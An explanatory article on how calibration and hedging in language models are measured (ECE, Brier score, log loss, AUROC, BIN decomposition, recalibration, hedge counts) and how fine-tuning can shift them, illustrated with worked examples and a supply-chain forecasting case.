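# Measuring calibration and hedging in language models, and how fine-tuning changes them

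## What do calibration and hedging mean for a language model?

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. Its answers carry some degree of confidence, which may show in a number, in the choice of words, or only in probabilities that the reader never sees. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the answers are correct. If a model is calibrated, about 70% of the claims to which it gives a 70% probability are true. Hedging means softening an answer, either with words such as "possibly" or with a forecast close to the middle of the scale. Developers usually fine-tune a model, which means training it further after its long initial training. Fine-tuning can change both calibration and hedging, sometimes with little change to the answers themselves.

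*Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, 2026) gives an example from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that was fine-tuned to forecast supply-chain shocks from news articles. The model had to estimate the probability that an index of disruption in the trade in waste and residues would rise by more than 0.46 in December 2025. In November the index stood at 0.97, up 0.28 from October. Before fine-tuning, the model answered 0.2, commenting that such a jump seemed large and concluding "Likely not". After fine-tuning, it answered 0.30 to the same prompt, with much longer reasoning. It first treated monthly changes as random draws around the latest rise, which gave about 0.35, then as draws around zero, which gave about 0.16. It then considered some mixed news and chose a probability between the two, noting that "a change exceeding 0.46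 remains a tail event".

We cannot tell which forecast was better from one question, even with the December figure, because an event with a 30% chance happens three times in ten. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about a forecast of 0.7, which it calls calibrated "only in aggregate". The two forecasts do show that wording can fail to match a change in probability. The probability rose by half, while the phrase beside it went from "likely not" to "a tail event", which if anything sounds more dismissive.

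### Four places to read confidence

At every step, a language model's output layer calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one), and the software then picks a token. The *answer probability* is the probability that this layer gives to an answer. It is easy to read for multiple-choice questions. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, take the probabilities of the letters A to D where the answer belongs, rescale them to sum to one, and use the largest as the model's confidence. For answers that span several tokens, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that an answer does not score low merely because it is long. The answer probability also depends on the text before the answer. The same answers had an average probability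 of 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 inside the prompt that had produced them.

When a model writes "0.30" as a forecast, the probability it assigns to those characters is separate from the 30% chance they express. For example, it may write "0.30" with near certainty. To get a forecast from the output layer, a researcher has to ask for a Yes or No answer and read the probability of "Yes".

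The 0.2 and the 0.30 above are *stated confidence*, a number or level that the model writes out. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), an early study, has GPT-3 answer 952 − 55 with 897, followed by "61%" or "Medium" as its confidence. Anyone can collect stated confidence, even from commercial models whose developers don't release token probabilities. But stated confidence is itself generated text, and nothing in the way a model generates text forces the confidence it states to match the answer probability.

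Most users see the model's *wording*. The linguist George Lakoff argued in 1973 that things belong to everyday categories to varying degrees, and that hedges make statements fuzzier or less fuzzy. Readers also don't agree on a single probability for a given hedge. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages for lower and upper bounds on the probability the AI seemed to assign to its answer, and they represent each phrase by a spread of probabilities instead of a point. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses the word "decisiveness" for how certain an assertion sounds to a reader.

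Finally, there is *agreement among repeated samples*. Picking a token usually involves a random draw, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Terranova and colleagues ask each question ten times and take the share of the most common answer, so seven matching answers out of ten give 0.7. For forecasts written as probabilities, one can look at the spread of the numbers instead. If ten runs all give 0.30, the model is consistent, though the forecast is still far from certain. This variation between runs also limits what the waste example shows, because each printed forecast is a single draw, and a second run of the original model might well have given 0.3.

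### The chance of an event and the chance of being right

Papers use the word "calibrated" for two properties, often without specifying which. If a model has *event calibration*, about 30% of the events to which it gives a 30% probability will occur. If it has *answer calibration*, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence will be correct.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, work with event calibration. Their model reads news up to a certain date and gives the probability that something will happen later. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, also study forecasting, but their questions need a short free-text answer, such as a name. They record the model's answer, its confidence and whether the answer was right, so they are measuring answer calibration. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe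 a variant in which the model estimates its chance of success before it answers, and researchers compare the estimate with the share of correct answers over repeated attempts. An earlier paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), uses both ideas. It first defines calibration in terms of outcomes and their frequencies, then treats it as a step towards testing whether a model can predict which questions it will get right.

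A trivia question has one correct answer, and a model that had learned every fact should give that answer a probability of 100%. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) asked models to predict facts about people from US census records, for instance whether someone with a certain age and other listed traits earned more than $50,000. People with the same listed traits have different incomes, so even the best possible predictor must often give middling probabilities. A change that pushes all of a model's probabilities towards 0 and 1 could therefore improve its calibration on easy trivia but worsen it on predictions like these.

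For yes-or-no questions, one can convert the probability of an event into confidence in an answer, and a probability that is too high can correspond to an answer that is underconfident. In the supply-chain study, shocks followed 10.4% of the test questions. A model that gave a probability of 0.2 to every question would have predicted shocks at nearly double the true rate. Those forecasts would amount to answering "no" with 80% confidence, and "no" was right 89.6% of the time, so the model would have been underconfident in its answers.

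### Overconfidence, hedging and abstention

The *overconfidence gap* is a model's mean confidence in its answers minus the share of those answers that are correct. A model with a mean confidence of 90% that gets 70% right has a gap of +20 points and is overconfident. The imaginary model above has a gap of −9.6 points and is underconfident.

It is also a case of *numeric hedging*, which means giving forecasts that stay closer to 50% than the evidence and the outcomes warrant. Nobody can diagnose numeric hedging from a single forecast. The forecast on the waste question moved closer to 50% when it rose from 0.2 to 0.30, but the index had just risen sharply, and if three in ten such questions resolve as Yes, 0.30 is the right forecast.

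*Verbal hedging* is the use of words or phrases that soften a statement. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), which defines hedging language this way, gives "somewhat" and "possibly" as examples. A grader can still mark a hedged answer right or wrong.

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention, defines *abstention* as the refusal to answer. It treats abstention as a spectrum that overlaps with hedging, including expressions of uncertainty and partial refusals, where the model declines to answer and then offers a guess. It also includes refusals on grounds of harm, which may have nothing to do with confidence. For example, a model can decline to explain a poison even if it would get the chemistry right. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline unanswerable questions, uses a second model as judge and gives it "I am not sure" as an example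 of abstention. Another study could easily count those words as a hedge, so two papers may report different amounts of hedging for the same behaviour.

Forecasting studies can prevent the model from abstaining. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents, uses a prompt that rules out "uncertain" as an answer and requires the model to express its uncertainty through probabilities. The prompt also discourages automatically splitting probability evenly between the options, which is necessary because a model that can't abstain can still assign 0.5 to everything.

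### Warranted hedges, empty hedges and useless calibration

A hedge such as "possibly" is useful when a model puts it only on the answers it tends to get wrong, because readers then know which answers to check. Putting it on every answer gives them no such information, even when the overall tone suits the overall error rate. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes the numerical equivalent. A model that assigns 0.6 confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

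Yona and colleagues propose that a model's hedges should reflect how consistent its answers are, rather than whether they are true. "I am uncertain" should mean that the model would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again, and "I am confident" that it would probably repeat itself. Researchers can check this without an answer key, which is an advantage. But as Yona and colleagues acknowledge, this standard would allow a model that gives the same false answer every time to sound sure. A hedge can therefore be justified by the model's inconsistency or by its record of errors, and the two don't always occur together.

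Calibrated forecasts can also be uninformative. *Calibeating* (2022) compares two weather forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One gives a 100% chance of rain before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while the other gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps people decide whether to carry an umbrella. The paper also cites Foster and Vohra's 1998 result that some procedure guarantees calibrated forecasts whatever the weather. Calibration alone is therefore a poor test of expertise, because a forecaster can achieve it without knowing anything about weather.

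A better forecaster can be less well calibrated. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, with one question for each cardinal on whether he will become Pope. A forecaster who gives everyone 1% is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one in a hundred succeeds. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the others. One in five of the 10% forecasts comes true and none of the 0.5% forecasts do, so this forecaster is less well calibrated, though the forecasts are more useful. Part of the difference is due to chance, because there are so few questions. But *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) notes that more informative predictions are harder to calibrate in general.

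### How developers change a model

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model gives a higher probability to the actual next token across huge amounts of text. The result, a *base model*, continues text but does not reliably follow requests. Instruction tuning then trains the base model in the same way on a smaller set of requests paired with good responses.

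In preference training, people compare responses instead of giving the model an example to copy. Often a second model learns to predict their choices, and the training makes the preferred kind of response more likely. Nothing in this procedure checks confidence against the facts. If people prefer a firm tone, the model will drift towards one.

Reinforcement learning on checked answers scores them with a test instead of a judge. The model produces several attempts, a program scores each one, and training adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. In mathematics the score is usually right or wrong, and Sarfati and colleagues point out that such a reward does not distinguish a confident error from a cautious guess. Forecasts can be checked only by waiting for the event or by using past events whose outcomes the model has not seen. *Future-as-Label* has the model make four forecasts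 per question, scores each against the outcome, and reinforces those that score above the average of the four. The score depends on the probability the model gave, so a confident wrong forecast scores worse than a hesitant one.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the number of weights that any of this fine-tuning has to train. The original weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only a small addition to them. If W is a large table of weights, the fine-tuned model uses W + BA, where B and A are two thin tables whose product has the same shape as W. The rank is the number of columns in B and rows in A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table and a rank of 32, LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Turtel and colleagues trained the model in the opening example this way, with rank-32 adapters and rewards from resolved outcomes.

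In weight editing, researchers choose particular weights and calculate a change to them directly, rather than training the model in many small steps. They might do this to replace one stored fact with another. Researchers who want to change a single fact have no particular reason to check the model's confidence on other questions, so they may not notice if it changes.

### Why a change in confidence matters

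Readers trust confident language, and Terranova and colleagues warn that fluent, badly calibrated wording leads people to rely on wrong answers. Software also acts on a model's confidence. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) lists several uses, including deciding when to look something up, how much computing to use, when to call a tool and when to involve a person. A model working as an agent, taking many steps by itself, may skip a search it needed if its confidence number is too high.

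Measuring accuracy often won't reveal such a change. If any forecast under 50% counts as "no", the model's answer in the waste example is "no" both before and after fine-tuning. But a manufacturer that books a backup supplier whenever the risk of a shock reaches 25% would pay for the supplier if it used the fine-tuned model, and would do nothing if it used the original model on the same news.

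## How is calibration measured, and what can each number hide?

To measure calibration, a researcher needs the model's probability and the actual outcome for each question. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that most benchmarks already supply both. Yet they found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine widely used models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

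Three imaginary models show how the common measures differ. All three forecast the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and 50 of these resolve as Yes. Model A gives a 0.7 probability of Yes to 50 of the questions, and 35 of those resolve as Yes. It gives 0.3 to the other 50, and 15 of those resolve as Yes. Model B sorts the questions into the same two groups but gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Model C gives 0.5 to every question. So A is calibrated, B is overconfident and C hedges completely.

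| Measure | Model A (0.7 and 0.3) | Model B (0.9 and 0.1) | Model C (always 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.611 | 0.765 | 0.693 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

A and C tie on ECE, B and C tie on the Brier score, and A and B tie on AUROC. Log loss differs for all three, but B scores worse than C even though B ranks the questions usefully by confidence and C doesn't rank them at all.

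### Reliability diagrams and calibration errors

A reliability diagram groups forecasts of similar size into bins and plots one point per bin, with the mean forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of Yes outcomes on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Model A has points at (0.3, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.7), and model C has a single point at (0.5, 0.5). Model B's points, at (0.1, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.7), lie off the diagonal.

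Many papers instead plot accuracy against confidence in an answer, where a point below the diagonal means overconfidence and a point above it means underconfidence. This rule doesn't work for forecasts of events, where overconfidence appears as a line flatter than the diagonal. B's point at (0.1, 0.3) lies above the diagonal but shows overconfidence, because a forecast of 0.1 amounts to 90% confidence in "no", and "no" was right only 70% of the time.

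The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |f_b − y_b|

Here n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b, N is the total number of forecasts, f_b is the bin's mean forecast and y_b is its share of Yes outcomes. For answers, f_b is the mean confidence and y_b is the accuracy. In both of B's bins, f_b and y_b differ by 0.2, so B's ECE is 0.2.

Bins of equal width can end up very unequally filled. The adaptive calibration error (ACE) sorts the forecasts and cuts them into R groups of equal size, so that every group has the same weight:

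ACE = (1/R) × Σ |f_r − y_r|

Neither number shows the direction of the error. For that, Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, use a signed miscalibration score:

MCS = Σ (n_b / N) × (confidence_b − accuracy_b)

Without the absolute value, the sum no longer depends on the bins and equals mean confidence minus overall accuracy, which is the overconfidence gap. B's gap is +0.2 when each forecast counts as an answer. Subtracting the share of Yes outcomes from B's mean forecast instead gives 0, because the forecasts of 0.9 are too high by as much as the forecasts of 0.1 are too low. Errors can also cancel between answers. If a model gives 90% confidence to half its answers and 50% to the rest, and gets 70% right in each half, its gap is 0 but its ECE is 0.2.

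### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome y is 1 for Yes and 0 for No:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

To see why it is a proper scoring rule, suppose the true probability of Yes is q and the forecaster reports p. The penalty is (1 − p)² with probability q, and p² with probability 1 − q. The expected penalty is therefore

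q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q). The other part, (p − q)², is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the forecaster does best by reporting the true probability.

Some sensible-looking penalties lack this property. With the distance |p − y|, the expected penalty is q + p(1 − 2q). If q is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.42 for an honest report but only 0.30 for a report of 1. A forecaster who wants a good score would then claim certainty about everything more likely than not.

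The formula also explains why B and C tie. In the group where 70% of questions resolve as Yes, forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 are both 0.2 away from the true rate, so each adds 0.04 to the unavoidable 0.21. The Brier score penalizes overshooting and hedging equally when the distance is the same, so it wouldn't change if fine-tuning turned a model like C into a model like B.

Log loss treats the two errors differently:

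Log loss = −(1/N) × Σ (y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p))

The log score is the same quantity without the minus sign, so higher is better. It is also proper. The expected loss changes with p at the rate (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative below q and positive above it, so the minimum is again at p = q. But the penalty grows much faster near 0 and 1. Model B's loss is 2.303 on each of the 30 questions where its forecast favored the wrong outcome, while C's is 0.693 on every question. If an event happens after a model gave it a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9, and if the model gave it 0, the loss is infinite.

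Researchers usually clip extreme forecasts to prevent infinite penalties. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) clip every probability to between 0.001 and 0.999, so a forecast of one in a million gets the same score as one in a thousand. They trained versions of one model with different proper scoring rules as rewards, and the best version depended on the measure. One had the best Brier score (0.1648) and AUROC, while another had a slightly worse Brier score (0.1653) but the best log score and the lowest ECE.

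### AUROC

AUROC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly drawn Yes question has a higher forecast than a randomly drawn No question, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(p_yes > p_no) + ½ × P(p_yes = p_no)

The 50 Yes questions and 50 No questions make 2,500 pairs. Model A puts 35 × 35 = 1,225 of them in the right order and 15 × 15 = 225 in the wrong order. The other 1,050 are ties, which each count as half, so the AUROC is (1,225 + 525) / 2,500 = 0.70. Model B gives 0.9 and 0.1 where A gives 0.7 and 0.3. This changes none of the comparisons, so B also scores 0.70. All of C's pairs are ties, so it scores 0.50.

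Researchers also calculate AUROC for answers, as the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than an incorrect one. A and B both score 0.50 on this version because each has the same confidence in every answer, yes or no (70% for A and 90% for B), which doesn't help to identify the mistakes. The same forecasts can therefore have an AUROC of 0.70 or 0.50, depending on whether the researcher ranks events or answers.

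A difference in AUROC between two test sets may come from how hard the questions are. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) compared seven models on professionally translated exam questions. The answer version of AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in African languages. Keeping only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy matched that in the African languages, almost removed the difference, because the models' confidence was also a poor guide to correctness on hard English questions.

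### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, and a standard decomposition separates them. Suppose a share w_k of the forecasts have the value p_k, and a share q_k of those resolve as Yes. Let ȳ be the overall share of Yes outcomes. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) applies the identity used above to each group, which gives

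Brier score = Σ w_k (p_k − q_k)² + Σ w_k q_k(1 − q_k)

The last sum equals ȳ(1 − ȳ) − Σ w_k (q_k − ȳ)², and so

Brier score = Σ w_k (p_k − q_k)² − Σ w_k (q_k − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The first term, *reliability*, is the squared calibration error, so lower is better despite its name. The second, *resolution*, grows as the groups' outcomes move away from the overall average. The third, *uncertainty*, depends only on the questions.

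| | Reliability | − Resolution | + Uncertainty | = Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Model B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

B's overconfidence exactly uses up what it gains by sorting the questions. C gains nothing and loses nothing.

The uncertainty term makes Brier scores from different question sets hard to compare. In the supply-chain study, where the rate of shocks was 10.4%, a forecaster who always gave 0.104 would have scored about 0.093, far better than model A's 0.21, without distinguishing one question from another. A skill score corrects for this by dividing the improvement over a simple reference forecaster by the reference's score. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes a version in which only a positive score indicates skill. With C as the reference, A's skill score is (0.25 − 0.21) / 0.25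 = 0.16 and B's is zero.

The decomposition is exact only if all the forecasts in a bin are identical. When researchers put forecasts of 0.62 and 0.68 into one bin, the three terms may not add up to the Brier score, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) notes. Adding terms for the variation within bins corrects the sum.

### Bias, information and noise

A second decomposition, called BIN, separates a forecaster's errors by source. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) developed it in *Bias, Information, Noise* for people in a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence. They illustrate its three components with a forecaster who must give the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both come up heads.

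Suppose forecasters must give the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. One who has seen neither toss should say 0.25. One who has seen the first toss should say 0.5 after heads and 0 after tails, and this variation follows the outcome, so it is *information*. One who has seen neither toss but wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 0.36, and this error is *bias*. One who mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for one of the two will also say 0.5 or 0, but this variation is unrelated to the outcome, so it is *noise*.

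The full model assumes that each event happens if and only if a hidden quantity Z, with a variance of 1, is above zero. The forecaster's reading of the evidence is another quantity, X.

- Bias = mean of X − mean of Z
- Information = covariance of X and Z
- Noise = variance of X − covariance of X and Z

The forecast is then Φ(X / √(1 − information)), where Φ turns a value on the normal curve into a probability.

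The method assumes that X and Z follow a normal distribution, that forecasters within a group are interchangeable, and that questions are independent and share the same base rate. It also assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise, since otherwise they would correct for them and the forecasts would not show them. Satopää and colleagues tested the method on simulated data that violated the normality and independence assumptions, and it still recovered the true values reasonably well.

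To compare two groups, the method estimates how much each component contributes to the difference in their Brier scores. Because the components interact, each one's contribution depends on the order in which they are changed, so Satopää and colleagues averaged over all six possible orders. They also recoded the tournament data so that Yes always meant a change from the status quo. Without this rule, "Will the minister resign?" and "Will the minister stay?" would give biases of opposite sign.

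For language models, repeated samples can take the place of different people. Turtel and colleagues drew five forecasts for each of 965 questions and fitted the model to all 4,825. Knowing the components helps in judging whether averaging several forecasts will improve them. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging helps almost entirely by removing noise, so it would do little for a language model whose samples all share the same bias.

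BIN is less suited to measuring overconfidence and hedging. Model B has no bias in BIN's sense, because its average forecast of 0.5 is correct. If variances and covariances are taken directly from the probabilities, as in the coin example, A has 0.04 of information and no noise, while B has 0.08 of each, although both models sort the questions identically. A timid version that gave 0.6 and 0.4 would have a variance of 0.01 and a covariance of 0.02, and hence a noise of −0.01. The full BIN model does not allow negative noise, so it would probably treat such hedging as a lack of information, whereas a reliability diagram would show the hedging directly.

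### How bins and small samples distort ECE

ECE depends on the bins, which the researcher chooses. Sometimes the choice hardly matters. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) calculated the ECE of one set of confidence scores under five binning rules and got values from 0.133 to 0.156. Two corrected versions of the scores had lower ECE under every rule, and always ranked in the same order. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that ECE differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins for GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Most of the model's stated confidences were round numbers such as 90, 95 and 100, so moving one bin boundary could put a large share of the answers in a different bin.

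Changing the number of bins can reverse how models rank on calibration. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared versions of an image classifier using 5 bins and 2,000 bins. The more accurate versions looked better calibrated with one setting and worse with the other.

With two alternatives, the researcher doesn't have to choose the number of bins. ECE-sweep, which *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses, adds bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. Smooth ECE replaces the bins with a moving average and sets its width from the data. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) fixes that width at 0.05 to make its results comparable with older ones, but this makes the choice partly arbitrary again. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) argues that smooth ECE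 still has ECE's other major drawbacks, and proposes EURO, a score that measures how useful the confidence is for making decisions.

Small samples push ECE upwards. Suppose model A's forecasts of 0.7 and 0.3 match the true probabilities. In a fresh set of 100 questions, the observed shares would still differ from 0.7 and 0.3 by chance, and A's ECE would average about 0.05. If its forecasts varied slightly and filled ten bins with ten questions each, the average would be about 0.11. An increase from 0.05 to 0.08 after fine-tuning, measured on a few hundred questions, may therefore be due to chance.

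Binning also gives hedging an advantage. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, imagine events whose true probabilities lie anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who reports each probability exactly never gives the same number twice. If every distinct number has its own bin, each bin contains one outcome, which is 0 or 1, so the ECE is at least 1/3. A forecaster who always gives 0.5 has a single large bin and an ECE close to zero. Wider bins reduce this advantage but don't remove it. So the fine-tuned model with the lowest ECE may be the one that hedges most.

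Hartline and colleagues propose the *averaged two-bin calibration error* (ATB) as a replacement. It cuts the probability scale at a random point and sums the errors (forecast minus outcome) on each side. It then squares the two sums, adds them and divides by the square of the number of questions. The score is the average over all possible cuts. Chance adds the same expected amount to every forecaster's score, so nobody gains by misreporting. For the 100 questions above, ATB is 0.016 for B and 0 for A and C. A low score still doesn't show that the forecasts are informative. Lu and colleagues extend the approach to questions with several options, and in their experiments the ranking of classifiers was much more stable when the number of bins changed.

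Errors within a bin can cancel out. Suppose a bin from 0.6 to 0.7 contains 50 forecasts of 0.61, all of which come true, and 50 forecasts of 0.69, of which 15 come true. The mean forecast and the share of Yes outcomes are both 0.65, so the bin adds nothing to ECE, even though each group's forecast is 39 points away from its share of Yes outcomes. With a single bin for the whole scale, even model B has an ECE of 0.

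Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, propose rankECE, a measure that doesn't use bins. It sorts the questions by forecast, multiplies each question's error (outcome minus forecast) by the next one's, and averages the products. In B's upper group, the error is +0.1 in 70% of cases and −0.9 in 30%, which averages −0.2. The product of two such errors averages 0.04, the square of B's calibration error. For a calibrated model, the products average zero. The basic version assumes that no two forecasts are equal, which rarely holds for a model that often repeats a forecast such as 0.95, but an appendix extends it to ties.

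Chatterjee and Barber also explain why no estimate can be perfect. If a model's forecasts cover a continuous range, the true frequencies might jump up and down between any two neighbouring forecasts, and no amount of data rules this out. In such cases, which are unlikely in practice, rankECE will be too low.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) measures miscalibration by how much correcting a model's probabilities would improve its score. For example, replacing B's 0.9 with 0.7 and its 0.1 with 0.3 lowers its Brier score from 0.25 to 0.21, and this drop of 0.04 is the reliability term. V-ECE applies the same idea to absolute errors, so it estimates ordinary ECE without bins. It fits the correction on some questions and measures the improvement on others, so its estimate tends to be slightly too low, whereas binned ECE tends to be too high. V-ECE can also report overconfidence and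 underconfidence separately, which would reveal the miscalibration in the mixed model whose signed gap was zero.

### Accuracy, answer options and the meaning of ACE

When a model becomes more accurate, its ECE can improve even if it expresses confidence as before. Suppose two models give 100% confidence to every answer. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, their ECEs are 0.1 and 0.4. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such differences in ECE partly reflect differences in accuracy. In 40 comparisons between pairs of models, the greater one model's advantage in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other's (correlation −0.67).

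They correct for this by comparing models at matched accuracy. One method keeps only the questions that both models get right or both get wrong, typically 78% of them. Another gives more weight to the stronger model's wrong answers until its weighted accuracy equals the weaker model's. With accuracy matched, the model that had looked better calibrated often turned out to be worse calibrated.

These corrected numbers can also make a calibrated model look overconfident. For example, if a model gives every answer 70% confidence and gets 70% right, matching it to a model that gets 50% right lowers its reweighted accuracy to 50% but leaves its confidence at 70%. Its ECE rises from 0 to 0.2. The matched comparison measures how much confidence each model places in the same mix of right and wrong answers. Users still need the ordinary ECE to check whether answers given 70% confidence are right 70%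 of the time.

Calibration measures can also mislead when accuracy is very low. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), Llama 3 had its worst ECE in Chinese (0.419), but its Chinese Brier score (0.196) was nearly its best outside English. Its accuracy in Chinese was 23.1% on four-option questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. The paper recommends against interpreting calibration measures when accuracy is no better than chance.

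Most studies of multiple-choice questions measure calibration only for the option the model chose. Suppose that on many similar four-option questions, a model gives A 60%, B 40%, and C and D 0%. A is correct 60% of the time and C the other 40%. The ECE for the chosen answer is zero, but comparing probability with frequency for every option gives errors of 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, which average 0.2. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) describes the static calibration error, which makes this comparison using bins for every option. It would detect a fine-tuning method that kept the top answer calibrated but made the probabilities of the other options much less accurate.

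"ACE" means different things in different papers. Hasegawa and colleagues use it for calibration error computed over equal-sized groups of chosen answers. In the multilingual paper, it means adaptive calibration error computed over every option. Yang and colleagues use it for "accuracy-controlled evaluation", a way of comparing models that can use ECE or the Brier score.

### Platt scaling, temperature scaling and what they leave unchanged

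Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities after it has produced them. Platt scaling first converts the probability into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which run from minus infinity to plus infinity with 0.5 at zero. It then multiplies by a positive number a and adds a number b:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

A researcher chooses the values of a and b that give the best log loss on one set of questions, then applies them to other questions. Changing b moves all the forecasts towards Yes or all towards No, while changing a moves them closer to 0.5 or further from it.

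Temperature scaling has only one number, the temperature T. For yes-or-no questions it is Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0. For several options, it divides the output layer's raw scores by T before turning them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

A temperature above 1 makes a model less confident. With T = 2.59, model B's 0.9 becomes 0.7 and its 0.1 becomes 0.3, so its forecasts match model A's. A temperature below 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, which can correct numeric hedging. But no temperature changes model C's forecasts, because its log-odds are zero and stay zero when divided.

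AUROC depends only on which forecast in each pair is higher, so a strictly increasing correction cannot change it, because it preserves order and ties. For example, Grimbly shows that Platt scaling lowered the calibration error in African languages but did not let a model answer a larger share of questions within its English error rate. Starting with its most confident answers, a model could answer 7.6% of the questions on the translated exam while staying within that rate.

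Isotonic regression, a common correction, is not strictly increasing. It fits a step function that never decreases, so all forecasts on the same step become equal, and these ties can change AUROC. It is more flexible than temperature scaling but doesn't always reduce ECE more. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, isotonic regression lowered ECE from 0.143 to 0.108, while temperature scaling lowered it to 0.073.

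Temperature scaling can change AUROC when there are more than two options, because it can change the order of questions by confidence. It preserves the order of the options within each question, so the model's answers stay the same, but the new top probability also depends on how the rest was divided among the other options. Suppose the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48 on one question, with almost nothing on the other two options, and 0.73, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.09 on another. With T = 2, the top probability becomes about 0.51 on the first question and 0.49 on the second, so the model is now more confident on the first.

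## How is hedging measured?

Recalibration changes a model's probabilities but not its wording. Researchers measure hedging in the wording by counting cautious words, asking another language model how sure the text sounds, or converting phrases into probabilities. They also count refusals and measure how far numerical forecasts are from a neutral value such as 50%. *Faithfulness* measures compare the wording with the model's own uncertainty.

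### Counting hedges and boosters

The word lists come from linguistics. Lakoff wrote about hedges, and Ken Hyland later studied them in research articles, along with *boosters*, words such as "clearly" and "certainly" that strengthen a claim. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) counts both, using lists drawn from Hyland's work that have no words in common. Its program puts the text in lower case, strips the punctuation and counts only whole words, so "unlikely" doesn't count as "likely". It gives the number of hedges and boosters per 1,000 words.

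Their experiment also tests the method. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 conference papers in a more confident style and in a more cautious one, with instructions to keep the content the same. The originals had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6. Boosters changed in the opposite direction, from 1.9 in the originals to 3.2 in the confident versions and 0.7 in the cautious ones. The count can therefore detect a large, deliberate change in tone. Detecting smaller changes takes a lot of text. The originals and the confident versions differ by one hedge in about 1,400 words, so a researcher with 200-word forecast explanations would need at least a couple of hundred from each version of a model to detect a difference of that size.

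It is better to report hedges and boosters separately than to subtract one from the other. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues had language models review the papers, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three models. Removing boosters had a smaller effect, which was significant only for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

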